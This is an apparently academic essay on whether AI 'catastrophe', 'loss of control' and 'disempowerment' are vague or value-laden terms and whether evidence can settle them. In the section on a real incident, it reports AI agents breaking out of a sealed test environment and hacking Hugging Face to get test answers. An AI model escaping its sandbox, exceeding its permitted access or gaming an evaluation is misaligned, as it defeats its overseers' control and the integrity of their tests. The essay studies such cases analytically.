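# Catastrophe, loss of control and disempowerment: can evidence settle whether they have happened?

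## What would it take for evidence to settle whether AI caused a catastrophe?

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are often about AI causing a catastrophe, people losing control of it, or it disempowering humanity. Forecasters estimate the probability of these outcomes, and researchers try to measure them. Legislators have adopted some of the same terms. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, contains both "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control".

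In ordinary use, a catastrophe is an event, usually sudden, that does great harm to many people. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Disempowerment is the loss of power by particular people or by humanity as a whole.

If an AI system kills everyone on Earth, that is clearly a catastrophe, a loss of control and disempowerment. A chatbot getting a recipe wrong is clearly none of these. Between them are borderline cases, where competent speakers who know all the facts still disagree or hesitate over whether a word applies. "Loss of control" covers an especially wide range. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Signals in the Noise* that it technically includes both a chatbot bypassing one of its safety rules and a superintelligent system that resists shutdown and gathers resources around the world.

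### What it means for a claim to resolve

A claim resolves when someone can declare, on the evidence, that it turned out true or false. The term comes from forecasting. On Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, every question has resolution criteria, which are rules the question's writer sets in advance for which observations make the answer yes or no. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advises writers to leave little room for discretion, define their terms to the point of pedantry, think through edge cases, and name a fallback in case their data source stops publishing. Metaculus normally rejects a question if its staff would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve it.

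The strictness helps in measuring forecasters' skill. One outcome can't distinguish a good forecaster who gives 70% from a worse one who gives 60%. That takes many resolved questions, and a question that ends in an argument doesn't help. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, and an arbiter had to step in, because the wording didn't settle what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant.

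Legislators need criteria so that developers can tell when a legal duty applies. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Part of the definition of such an incident depends on "catastrophic risk", which the legislature tied to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

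Researchers need to define their terms before they collect any data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, starts from the premise that measurement requires a clear definition. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single chat transcripts, so they defined disempowerment as something a single transcript could show. That was sensible, but it means the available data partly determined what counted as disempowerment.

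Written criteria do not always prevent disputes. In January 2026 American special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro at his compound in Caracas. Polymarket, a betting site, had been taking bets on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. It ruled that the raid did not count because its contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control" over part of the country. President Trump, meanwhile, had said that the Americans would "run" Venezuela. Quartz reported that the ruling left millions of dollars in bets unresolved. The raid was public, and the dispute was over whether to call it an invasion.

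### Why a question stays open

Suppose that an AI system running a region's power grid fails during a heatwave, and that people ask afterwards whether this was a catastrophe.

Facts may be missing. If the hospitals have lost their records, estimates of the dead might run from 20 to 4,000, and nobody can find the true number, though there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls this a relative borderline case, because the doubt depends on the methods available and better methods can remove it. For example, detectives who could not tell which identical twin had committed a murder made progress once they learned that twins have different fingerprints.

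Now suppose that the records survive and show exactly 47 deaths. People may still hesitate to call the event a catastrophe, because English speakers have never agreed on how many deaths make an accident a catastrophe. Nor have they agreed on how many hairs separate a bald man from the rest, which is the standard example in *Vagueness* (Varzi 2003). This is an absolute borderline case, meaning that no possible inquiry would settle it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man with two heads who loses one of them to an executioner. Examining the body would not settle whether he was decapitated.

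A legislature can supply the missing edge by stipulation. California's line is at more than 50 people, so 47 deaths with no serious injuries fall short and 51 deaths would pass that part of the definition. There is a price, though. Someone who announces that "decapitate" shall mean "remove a head" has, on the encyclopedia's account, moved to a new topic that merely sounds like the old one. A stipulated threshold is not true or false. It can only be simple or clumsy, close to ordinary usage or far from it, useful or useless. Adding a middle category of "doubtful cases" doesn't help much either, since it is equally unclear at which death toll the doubtful cases begin. (Some philosophers deny that vagueness repeats itself in this way.)

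Differences in values also keep questions open, even when the evidence is complete. Suppose a freely elected parliament votes, within its constitution, to give AI systems permanent control of the budget, the courts and the army. Nobody is harmed, polls show a large majority in favour, and historians later have every vote, message and line of code. These records can't settle whether the handover was disempowerment, because the answer depends on values. One observer says it was, because no generation has the right to sign away the power of the next. Another sees a free people making a legitimate choice, and thinks it perverse to say that they lost power by getting what they voted for.

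The difference between descriptive and evaluative statements explains this. A descriptive statement, such as "The parliament voted 312 to 90", reports how things are. An evaluative statement, such as "The parliament had no right to do it", judges something to be good, bad, legitimate, unjust or worth having. Some words both describe and evaluate, and philosophers call the concepts they express "thick".

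The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson based a theory of ethics on a similar contrast. Ethical words convey some facts, but in Leslie Allan's summary of the theory, their main function is to express the speaker's attitude and invite the hearer to share it. Stevenson therefore distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Scientific methods can normally settle the first, and that may help settle the second, since people often dislike a policy only because they are mistaken about what it does. But according to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson concluded that people can agree completely about the facts and still disagree ethically.

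People can use the distinction without accepting the rest of Stevenson's theory. A philosopher who believes in moral facts can hold that one of the two judges of the handover is mistaken, and still concede that more polling data or computer logs won't show which one.

### The all-the-facts test

These situations look alike from the outside because in each, people are arguing about an open question. A two-step thought experiment can distinguish them.

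Two judges with opposed values who disagree about whether AI caused a catastrophe may lack only evidence, in which case they will agree once they have all the facts. If they still disagree but would agree if they shared the same values, an evaluative judgment divides them. If they would disagree even then, the disputed word is vague in this case, and only a stipulated threshold will settle the argument.

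In the heatwave with the lost records, the judges agree that it was a catastrophe as soon as they learn that 4,000 people died. If 47 people died, they may disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe, even if they grieve equally and want the same things done about the grid. The judges of the handover will keep disagreeing until they agree on whether one generation may give away the next generation's power.

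The first step resembles the Clairvoyance Test, a check that Metaculus recommends and credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Someone writing a question imagines handing it to a clairvoyant and asks whether she could say definitively if the criteria had been met. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that struggles to pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it is unclear how to tell one AI goal from another, or even what such a goal is. Decision analysts also use the clairvoyant, and they specify that she has perfect knowledge of events and measurable quantities but no judgment. A second step is therefore necessary, because when she cannot answer, the test does not show whether the problem is a vague word or a hidden question of values.

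The test is easy to misuse. The judges have to be given the facts in descriptive statements. If their file contains the sentence "the AI system seized power illegitimately", someone has presented a value judgment as a fact. The judges also have to hold opposed values, because two people with the same outlook may agree for that reason alone. And "all the facts" includes far more than any investigator will ever have, such as how many people would have died in the heatwave if human engineers had been running the grid. A question can therefore pass the test and still never be resolved in practice.

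People should also check whether evidence could settle a dispute before declaring that it is "just semantics" or "just values". For example, the question of where a snake's tail begins sounds as if it has no answer, but the encyclopedia points out that one can find the place by tracing down from the rib cage.

Some disputes involve both vague words and opposed values. One judge may want a low threshold for "catastrophe" because the label would release emergency money, while another wants a high one because the label would shut down an industry. How the judges respond to a compromise is a rough sign of which problem dominates. People who disagree only about a vague word will usually accept any reasonable round number, but the judges of the handover, who disagree about values, would not accept a midpoint.

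### A real incident under the test

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test they were taking. According to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days and suspected a leading AI company, but it lacked the evidence to determine which model was attacking it. OpenAI's own investigation later supplied that evidence and settled the question.

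It has proved harder to settle whether the hack was a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of that term, which California shares with New York and Illinois. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

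Some of the doubt here was factual, because public reports did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Some of it is about what "deceptive" means, since on one reading the agents deceived OpenAI and on another they simply used every available means to finish the task. The doubt about "materially" is harder to classify. The word is vague, but two people could also read it differently because they disagree about how much added danger a society should tolerate before a company has to disclose it.

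OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found at the end of November that no AI breakout had clearly met the state laws' definition. The additional facts had not settled the legal question, as one would expect if part of the problem is the definition's wording.

Commentators are similarly split over European law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", a term that covers events that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms, such as a death or serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, treat the Hugging Face hack as reportable, while Fischer and Presta say it arguably falls outside the definition. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but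 it is not binding. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

The terms used to describe causation are also vague. The test in SB 53 is whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. If a group released a pathogen after getting a tenth of its laboratory know-how from a chatbot, two investigators could have every transcript and fully agree that the deaths were a catastrophe, but they might still disagree over whether AI caused it.

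### The comfortable case

These words are harder to apply to one imagined future than to any incident so far. In that future, people live long, safe and prosperous lives, but AI systems make all the large decisions, including those about law, war and the economy, and people cannot overrule them.

Writers on AI risk describe futures of this kind in different terms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists disempowerment alongside extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and its cases of disempowerment include a large, materially prosperous human population that has permanently lost meaningful influence. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts "disempowerment" in quotation marks when discussing such futures and allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI systems.

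## Are "catastrophe", "loss of control" and "disempowerment" value judgments as well as descriptions?

Someone who calls the comfortable case "disempowerment" usually means it as a complaint. 80,000 Hours puts the word in quotation marks, which is one way to describe the case without complaining about it. If speakers can always do that, enough evidence about who makes which decisions would settle whether the word applies. If the complaint is part of the word's meaning, two people could agree on all of that evidence and still disagree about whether the word applies.

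Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether words can be both descriptions and value judgments, mostly using examples like "rude" and "courageous". In 1985 the British philosopher Bernard Williams called the ideas behind such words "thick concepts", and gave treachery, brutality and courage as examples. He described them as "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on how things are, and "action-guiding", because they often give someone a reason to act. He thought thin concepts, such as right and wrong, only guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the contrast with "selfish". Calling an act selfish marks it as bad in some way, but plenty of bad acts aren't selfish, since a selfish person must also put themselves ahead of others. Philosophers who believe in moral facts reject Williams's distinction, because they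 think whether an act is wrong also depends on how the world is. No definition is accepted by all sides, so the debate relies largely on examples.

### Can a description prove a thick claim?

In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that a value judgment can follow from plain facts. Her example was the word "rude", which condemns. She thought it inconsistent to accept that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect but deny that it is rude. By the same reasoning, a high enough death toll would prove that a catastrophe had happened, without any further judgment.

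R. M. Hare answered with the example of ethnic slurs, and other philosophers have since made the reply using "lewd". Suppose someone argues that an act was an overt sexual display, so it was lewd, and so it was bad in a way. A person who sees nothing wrong with sexual display can accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradiction, so the condemnation must come from a sexual morality that this person doesn't share. Foot's counter was that a thing is still a prune even if someone hates the word and will only say "dried plum". An admirer of AI government who accepts every fact about the comfortable case but refuses to call it disempowerment may be rejecting a value judgment, or may only be avoiding a word.

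### The disentangling argument

The best-known argument that thick words can't be treated as purely descriptive is John McDowell's, from 1981. He argued against the idea that a thick word is a neutral description with an attitude attached. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains his argument with the word "chaste".

If "chaste" were a description plus approval, the description alone would determine which things are chaste. An outsider who understood nothing of the sexual morality behind the word could then learn the description and predict what the community would call chaste in new cases. McDowell thought the outsider needn't share the community's admiration for chastity, but couldn't make these predictions "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration" (quoted in Elstein and Hurka 2009, *From thick to thin*). Williams similarly held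 that an anthropologist must at least imagine what the point of the word is for the people who use it. If both were right, no neutral description picks out exactly the chaste things.

The claim about the outsider rests mainly on its plausibility, though philosophers' poor record at this kind of task gives it some support. Nobody has managed to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without relying on an understanding of cruelty.

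A further thesis, shapelessness, would explain why they fail. It says that the things a thick word covers share no pattern that can be identified in purely descriptive terms. This is a stronger claim than saying that the word's meaning contains no such pattern. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, though nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the word "water". If cruelty is shapeless, studying cruel acts could not lead to a comparable discovery.

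### What shapelessness would mean for a resolution criterion

If "catastrophe" is shapeless, a criterion written in terms of deaths, dollars and duration will misclassify some possible cases. Adding a clause may fix one mismatch, but no number of clauses will fix them all. A forecasting question that uses the criterion will still resolve, but as a question about deaths, dollars and duration. Whether the choice of that substitute can be value-neutral is a separate matter.

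The forecaster could instead appoint a panel to judge whether a catastrophe has occurred. If McDowell is right, panellists with a shared outlook might agree on case after case without being able to write down their rule. But their agreement would be evidence about their outlook as well as about the event, and a panel with a different outlook might agree just as firmly on the opposite answer.

In practice this may be a modest problem. Shapelessness concerns all actual and possible cases, but a question that closes in 2030 only has to fit the cases that could plausibly arise by then.

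There is also reason to doubt that the problem has much to do with values. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that if evaluative words are shapeless, many other words are too. Perhaps the things we call pains share no pattern that anyone could state without psychological vocabulary, and philosophers of mind could accept that without drawing dramatic conclusions. Väyrynen also found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion anyone had explicitly defended was that the thesis is true for all we know, and Väyrynen replied that the same could be said of its being false. The bet on cultured meat and the Polymarket dispute fit the doubt about values well, since drafters failed to define even "restaurant" adequately, and that is hardly a moral term.

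Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be broken into parts must accept three views besides shapelessness. The first is holism, on which a feature that counts in favour of a judgment in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. The second is particularism, roughly the view that moral judgment doesn't rest on general principles. The third is that a thick concept is evaluative in itself, without borrowing its evaluation from thin concepts like good and bad.

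Holism about "catastrophe" sounds absurd at first, because ten thousand deaths would seem to count towards a catastrophe wherever they occur. But if a storm drowns ten thousand soldiers on their way to destroy a city, its people may call the storm a deliverance. A committed holist would take this as confirmation that deaths don't always count towards a catastrophe. Someone who prefers principles would say that the deaths were still terrible but the city's survival outweighed them, which seems to me the simpler account.

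### Taking the words apart

The philosopher Simon Blackburn denies that there are any thick concepts. He thinks there are only loaded words, whose evaluation is not part of the concept they express. "Frugal", for instance, is usually praise, but it becomes a criticism when applied to someone whose main job is dispensing hospitality. Blackburn also thinks we need to separate description from evaluation to criticise other people's attitudes. When men call adult women "cute", a critic wants to be able to identify the childlike, unthreatening manner the men are responding to and then object to their admiration of it.

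This view is the most encouraging for anyone writing a criterion, because they could remove the evaluative load and settle whether the remaining description applies. But even Elstein and Hurka, who want to reduce thick concepts to thin ones, concede that McDowell's argument is persuasive against analyses in which a description fully determines what the word covers. They list Blackburn among the philosophers who have offered such an analysis.

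Their own solution is to leave the description incomplete. They suggest that to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain features, as a distribution, that would make any distribution good. The meaning of the word doesn't specify those features, so an egalitarian who says equality is what matters and someone else who says merit are disagreeing about the same concept. (The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some concepts are permanently open to such disputes.) The description still limits what the term can apply to. Anyone who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" has misused the term, because helping a stranger isn't a distribution.

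Some words contain a second value judgment within their descriptive part. In Elstein and Hurka's analysis, courage involves accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm, so identifying courageous acts requires a view about which goals are good. "Meaningful influence", which people lose in some accounts of disempowerment, may work the same way. A vote on the colour of the national flag gives people influence, but whether that influence is meaningful depends on what is worth deciding.

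This rescues the analysis of thick words, but it gives little help to the person writing the criterion. McDowell and his two critics agree that description alone doesn't fix what an important thick word covers. The person writing the criterion therefore has only a partial description, which can exclude a chatbot's bad recipe from the catastrophes but can't settle every borderline case.

### Meaning or use?

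A separate dispute is about whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. On the semantic view it is, so "that was cruel" is true only if the act was bad in some way. On the pragmatic view, speakers convey the evaluation by using the word, much as someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" implies, but doesn't state, that some are left.

Each side has linguistic evidence. It sounds contradictory to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but in no way bad for being cruel, which favours the semantic view. But people who reject the ideal of chastity avoid asking "Is Isolde chaste?" as well as asserting that she is. The question doesn't claim that anyone is chaste, so using the word at all seems to convey approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pragmatic theories explain this well, though defenders of the semantic view have explanations too. Forecasters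 may notice the same effect when they ask "Will humanity be disempowered by 2100?", since someone enthusiastic about government by AI might object to the question before giving it any probability.

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a test for whether something is part of a remark's meaning or only inferred from it. If listeners only infer it, the speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "I ate some of the cookies, in fact all of them". But nobody can sensibly call Tom a bachelor and add that he may be married, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man.

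Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, ran this test on 868 native English speakers and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a training round. Participants read statements in which a speaker, Sally, said something and then took back part of what it conveyed. In one, Sally called Amy's behaviour rude and added that she wasn't saying anything negative about it. Participants rated whether Sally had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The statements used six positive and six negative thick adjectives, applied to either a person's behaviour or their character. For comparison, other participants rated statements in which Sally took back an ordinary implication or a strict entailment.

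| What Sally took back | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| An implication that depends on the particular context | 2.70 |
| An implication that holds across contexts, such as "some" suggesting "not all" | 3.04 |
| The praise in a positive thick word | 5.98 (behaviour), 6.22 (character) |
| The criticism in a negative thick word | 7.29 (behaviour), 7.21 (character) |
| A strict entailment, such as a couch being furniture | 7.33 |

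As a group, the thick words scored slightly but significantly below the entailments and far above the implications, so the results favour the semantic view without fully matching its prediction. The negative words alone did not differ significantly from the entailments. For behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "honest" 5.12, and every negative word scored higher than its positive partner.

No theory had predicted that gap. It had already appeared in a smaller study of 205 people by Willemsen and Reuter (2020), *Separability and the Effect of Valence*. A follow-up ruled out the explanation that the negative words were more intense, because participants rated the positive ones as stronger. Perhaps people can easily imagine someone being too honest but struggle to imagine cruelty being admirable. Or perhaps they disapprove of Sally for insulting Amy and then trying to take it back, in which case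 the ratings partly measure that disapproval.

The experiment has two limits when applied to AI. First, some kinds of pragmatic meaning are also hard to cancel, so a high rating doesn't prove that the evaluation is part of what makes the sentence true. Second, the researchers deliberately left out words that express disputed values, such as those of sexual morality. "Disempowerment" may be such a word when applied to a comfortable and well-governed humanity.

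### Risk and safety as a precedent

The nearest precedent for the AI terms comes from engineering. The Swedish philosopher Niklas Möller has argued that risk and safety are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of the project in which he developed this argument describes two camps of risk researchers. One treats risk as an objective property, so that a bridge is either safe to cross or not, and the other treats it as a subjective or social construction. The project rejected both positions. It concluded that no purely descriptive analysis captures risk or safety, but that their evaluative side doesn't threaten their objective side.

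A choice between two crash barriers shows how a term could be both a description and a value judgment. Suppose one design leads to ten deaths a year, spread across all road users, and the other to nine, all of them motorcyclists. Engineers can establish these figures as firmly as any others. It is less clear whether the second design is safer, because that depends partly on whether it matters who is killed.

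But "risky" does poorly on the cancellation test, since a climber can call a route risky without criticising it. Möller's case rests on the failure of descriptive analysis, and a word can resist such analysis without condemning anything. Kirchin (2017) allows for such words in *Thick Evaluation*, arguing that a concept can be evaluative even if some uses of it express no stance for or against. Kirchin accepts that this leaves a large grey area between evaluative and descriptive concepts. The three AI terms therefore raise two questions, whether the word condemns and whether applying it requires a value judgment.

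### Catastrophe

Calling something a catastrophe implies that it was bad. "It was a catastrophe, and nothing bad happened" sounds like a contradiction. Willemsen and Reuter didn't test the word, but it probably wouldn't score much lower than "cruel". If the fall of a dictatorship is a catastrophe for its generals, it is bad for them, even if it is a blessing for everyone else. A lawyer can say neutrally that an incident meets California's definition of "catastrophic risk", but only because the legislature has stipulated what the phrase means.

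"Catastrophe" is therefore thick, and condemnation is very probably part of its meaning. This matters less for evidence than one might expect, because people with opposed values nearly all think that mass death is bad. In a case like the deadly heatwave, they have no reason to argue about the evaluative part of the word. They start to disagree about it when the loss is something that only some of them value, such as human self-government.

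### Loss of control

"Loss of control" can describe an event without implying that it was bad. "The operators lost control of the system, and nothing bad happened" would be an ordinary sentence in an incident report. "They lost control of it, and that was good" sounds only a little stranger. Censors lose control of the press, and parents lose control of their grown children, often to everyone's benefit.

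"Loss of control" sounds unpleasant, but that is weak evidence that it expresses a value judgment. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, 2023) distinguishes thick words, which both describe and evaluate, from "value-associated" words like "homeless" and "broken", which arouse feelings without expressing approval or disapproval. In a standard dictionary of word sentiment, "empty" has the same negative score as "careless", though only "careless" is a criticism. "Loss of control" seems to be value-associated.

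"Loss of control" is the most descriptive of the three terms. Engineers can test whether an operator's command stops a system without agreeing on whether the system ought to stop. But deciding how much control is enough can still involve a value judgment, as deciding what is "safe" does.

### Disempowerment

"Humanity was disempowered, and that was good" sounds odd, though less odd than the sentence about a catastrophe. The oddness seems to come from the word "humanity", since "The secret police were disempowered, and that was good" sounds normal. By contrast, it still sounds odd to say that someone treated the secret police cruelly and that there was nothing bad about it. Whether "disempowered" sounds like a criticism depends largely on what the speaker thinks of those who lost power. This fits a loaded word better than one whose meaning includes condemnation.

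Whether "disempowerment" is a value judgment depends partly on its definition. The philosopher Adam Bales calls domination, a form of disempowerment, a thick concept. Domination means being subject to another's illegitimate power, so identifying it requires a view about legitimacy. If disempowerment means only that people no longer influence large decisions, the term is mostly descriptive, though someone must still judge which decisions are large.

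The meaning of "disempowerment" is unsettled, as the example of the parliament that voted to hand its powers to AI systems shows. One of the two observers of the vote denied that the word applied because the voters had consented. If "disempowerment" were simply a loaded word for losing power, both observers should have agreed that it applied and argued only about whether the result was bad.

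## Are these words contested by their nature, or only badly defined?

The two observers of the parliament's vote use "disempowerment" differently, and a committee could try to end their argument by writing one definition for everybody. That would work if the observers had merely been careless with the word, but not if each had good reasons for their usage, because the one whose definition was rejected would say the committee had defined the wrong thing.

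Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some words are contested by their nature. If two people disagree about whether a picture was painted in oils or tempera, they agree on what oil paint is, and one of them is wrong about the picture. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may have different ideas of what art is. Gallie thought people could dispute the proper use of words like "art" and "democracy" endlessly without being confused or dishonest. No argument would settle the dispute, but each side could have "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

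### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie's main illustration is an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points and no judges. Each team has its own style, so one relies on speed and another on accuracy. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and every team's supporters insist that their own team are the champions. An essentially contested concept, in Gallie's account, meets seven conditions:

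1. The word credits someone with a valued achievement. Calling a policy democratic, for instance, usually expresses approval.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole. Democracy includes the majority's power to remove a government, equal access to office and active participation by citizens.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders. In discussing art, some emphasise the work itself, some the audience's response and some the artist's aim.
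4. The achievement changes with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict. At no stage in the history of art could anyone say which new forms people would come to value.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria. The fast team's supporters know what the accurate team's supporters admire.
6. All sides claim to follow the same original model, which Gallie calls an exemplar. Very different political movements, for example, claim inspiration from the French Revolution.
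7. The rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or improve the achievement. The fast bowlers became so good partly because they wanted to win over the accurate team's supporters.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added two more, a shared exemplar and the benefits of rivalry, to exclude words that merely mix up two ideas. If the teams in his example had not learned from a common model, they might be playing different games. Gallie's real examples don't fit the conditions perfectly. Art, for instance, has no single exemplar because it has had several independent traditions.

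Evidence can still properly persuade one person in these disputes without settling the question for everyone. In Gallie's example, a wavering supporter of the team that bowls accurately may see the team that bowls fast give a superb performance and switch sides. Gallie thought this could be a rational change of mind, even though the same performance would impress a more committed supporter without converting them.

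### Is power one of these concepts?

Any dispute about what power is may carry over to disempowerment. In *Power* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power is essentially contested. All talk of power implies that one party, A, affects another, B. But people affect each other all the time, so anyone trying to identify power must decide which effects are significant. Lukes held that A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's interests. Applying this definition requires a view of what B's interests are, and Lukes compared three such views.

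The American political scientist Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven and recorded whose proposals won. On this approach, people's interests are the policies they openly support. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can keep an issue off the agenda, so they also counted grievances that never reached it. Lukes thought the most effective power is power over what people want, because people who want what they are given have no grievance. He therefore included "real interests", which people may not know they have.

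Suppose an AI system gradually persuades a population to want whatever the system was already going to do. Someone using Dahl's method would find no conflict, and so no sign of power, while someone using Lukes's might suspect great power but would have to show that the people's real interests differed from what they now wanted. Lukes thought evidence could test such claims. Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, had already objected that an analyst who assigns interests to people can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with the analyst.

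In 2005 Lukes called his earlier definition of power a mistake, because someone can have power without using it and can use it for other people's benefit. The old definition had the strange implication that AI systems running everything in people's interests would not be exercising power over them. But Lukes still held that disagreements about power are partly moral and political.

### Defining power without values

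Other theorists have tried to define power so that people with opposed values can agree on who has it. Felix Oppenheim hoped to rebuild ordinary political language for a value-neutral political science, according to *Clarifying the science wars* (2001). Peter Morriss treated power as a disposition, an idea that Morriss and Pansardi also discuss in *Power*. Calling dry sugar soluble takes no value judgment, and on this approach neither does saying what a person could do if they tried.

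Keith Dowding, who applies rational choice theory to politics, defines one kind of power as the ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so, and another as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, trace Dowding's work to Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck. For Barry, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, while power is the ability to change outcomes in the direction you want, against opposition if necessary. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful.

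On Barry's account, people in the comfortable case are lucky. They get what they want because the AI systems aim at the same things, and if those aims changed, people could do nothing about it. Someone who loves this future and someone who hates it can both accept that people in it have very little power over the large decisions. They would still disagree about whether that is bad. Dowding, in *Why should we care about the definition of power?*, regards this as an advantage, because making concepts as non-normative as possible brings moral and political disagreement into the open. (In an interview with Zan Boag, Dowding even doubted that definitions should come first, since scientists examined certain phenomena before they defined energy.)

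Dahl also wanted to define power and interests separately. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin considers Dahl's most compelling argument against Lukes to be that separate definitions still let people say everything they want to say about how power and interests are related. A forecaster could first ask whether people have lost influence over large decisions, and then whether the loss harmed them.

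Lukes and Haglund reply that Dowding's definition is as value-laden as any other. Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky" when governments protect their interests without being asked. They answer that politicians do this because ordinary business decisions affect politicians' chances of re-election, which looks like power on the capitalists' part. They add that talk of luck hides political choices about how much power capitalists have. If humanity lost control but remained comfortable, calling it lucky could similarly draw attention away from the companies and governments that handed over control.

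This is a good reason to be careful about adopting Dowding's definition, but a weaker reason to think that people with opposed values would apply it differently after adopting it. The capitalist example shows that the definition is unclear about influence people have without trying, which a clearer definition might fix.

Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, treats power as a family of overlapping ideas that includes domination, legitimate power and empowerment, and doubts that there is a single concept to define. Lukes and Dowding may therefore be describing different ideas in that family.

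### Scoring the three AI terms

None of the three AI terms meets all of Gallie's conditions, but disempowerment comes closest.

| Condition | Catastrophe | Loss of control | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a valued achievement | No, a disaster | No | No, but having power can be one |
| Has several parts | Yes, such as deaths, damage and duration | Yes: directing, correcting and stopping AI | Yes, such as having a say and being able to reverse decisions |
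| Allows different rankings of the parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes unpredictably | Yes, as new kinds of harm appear | Yes, as the technology changes | Yes, as people delegate new decisions |
| Each side defends its use against others | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, in cases like the parliament's vote |
| Has a shared exemplar | Only agreed examples | Only agreed examples | Yes, in struggles for self-government |
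| Benefits from rivalry | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |

Read strictly, Gallie's criteria for essentially contested concepts exclude all three terms, because none of them names an achievement. But Väyrynen notes in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* that scholars have applied Gallie's idea to "genocide" and "coercion", so evidently many of them allow terms for bad things. "Catastrophe" meets that looser condition, but "loss of control" does not, because people can use it without condemning anything.

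"Loss of control" is mainly a badly defined term, though it leaves room for reasonable disagreement. If one company's engineers can shut a system down but not change its aims, and another's can do only the reverse, it isn't obvious which company has less control. But an engineer who gives up a favourite definition for a common standard loses very little, and the standard makes incident reports easier to compare.

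By an exemplar, Gallie meant a model that people try to live up to. Political movements, for example, compete to be the true heirs of the French Revolution. "Catastrophe" has no exemplar in this sense, because although people agree on plenty of examples, such as the Black Death, nobody tries to live up to them.

A weaker version of the condition requires only a clear case that anchors the word's meaning. "Catastrophe" easily meets it, since human extinction, for example, is a clear case. People can then disagree about whether ten thousand deaths in a day or a lasting economic collapse is closer to that case.

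Disempowerment fits Gallie's model better, because people value self-government and have fought for it. The exemplar is the long history of colonised, enslaved and voteless people demanding a say in how they were ruled. Their rulers usually both ignored and mistreated them, so there was little need to ask which was the greater wrong. That question matters for a prosperous population under AI, which could be treated well and still have no say. Someone who thinks the main wrong was the lack of a say will see a close resemblance between this population and a colonised people, while someone who extrapolates from the same history but thinks the main wrong was the ill-treatment will see little.

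Part of this dispute does come from the word "power". Hannah Arendt, whose definition Lukes criticises, thought power belongs to a group acting together, and that leaders are "in power" only because the group has empowered them to act in its name. On that account, AI systems that govern with the people's support are still drawing on the people's power, whereas Barry's account implies that the people lost power as soon as the handover became irreversible. The two observers of the parliament's vote might therefore disagree only because they accept different accounts of power.

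Only part of the dispute over disempowerment comes from disagreement about what power is. People who agreed on one account of power would still have to decide whether "humanity" includes future generations and which decisions are large enough to matter.

### Contested does not mean evaluative

Gallie suspected that only words expressing a value judgment could have meanings that contain several parts, allow different rankings of those parts and change unpredictably. If he were right, finding all three features in an AI term would show that it expresses a value judgment.

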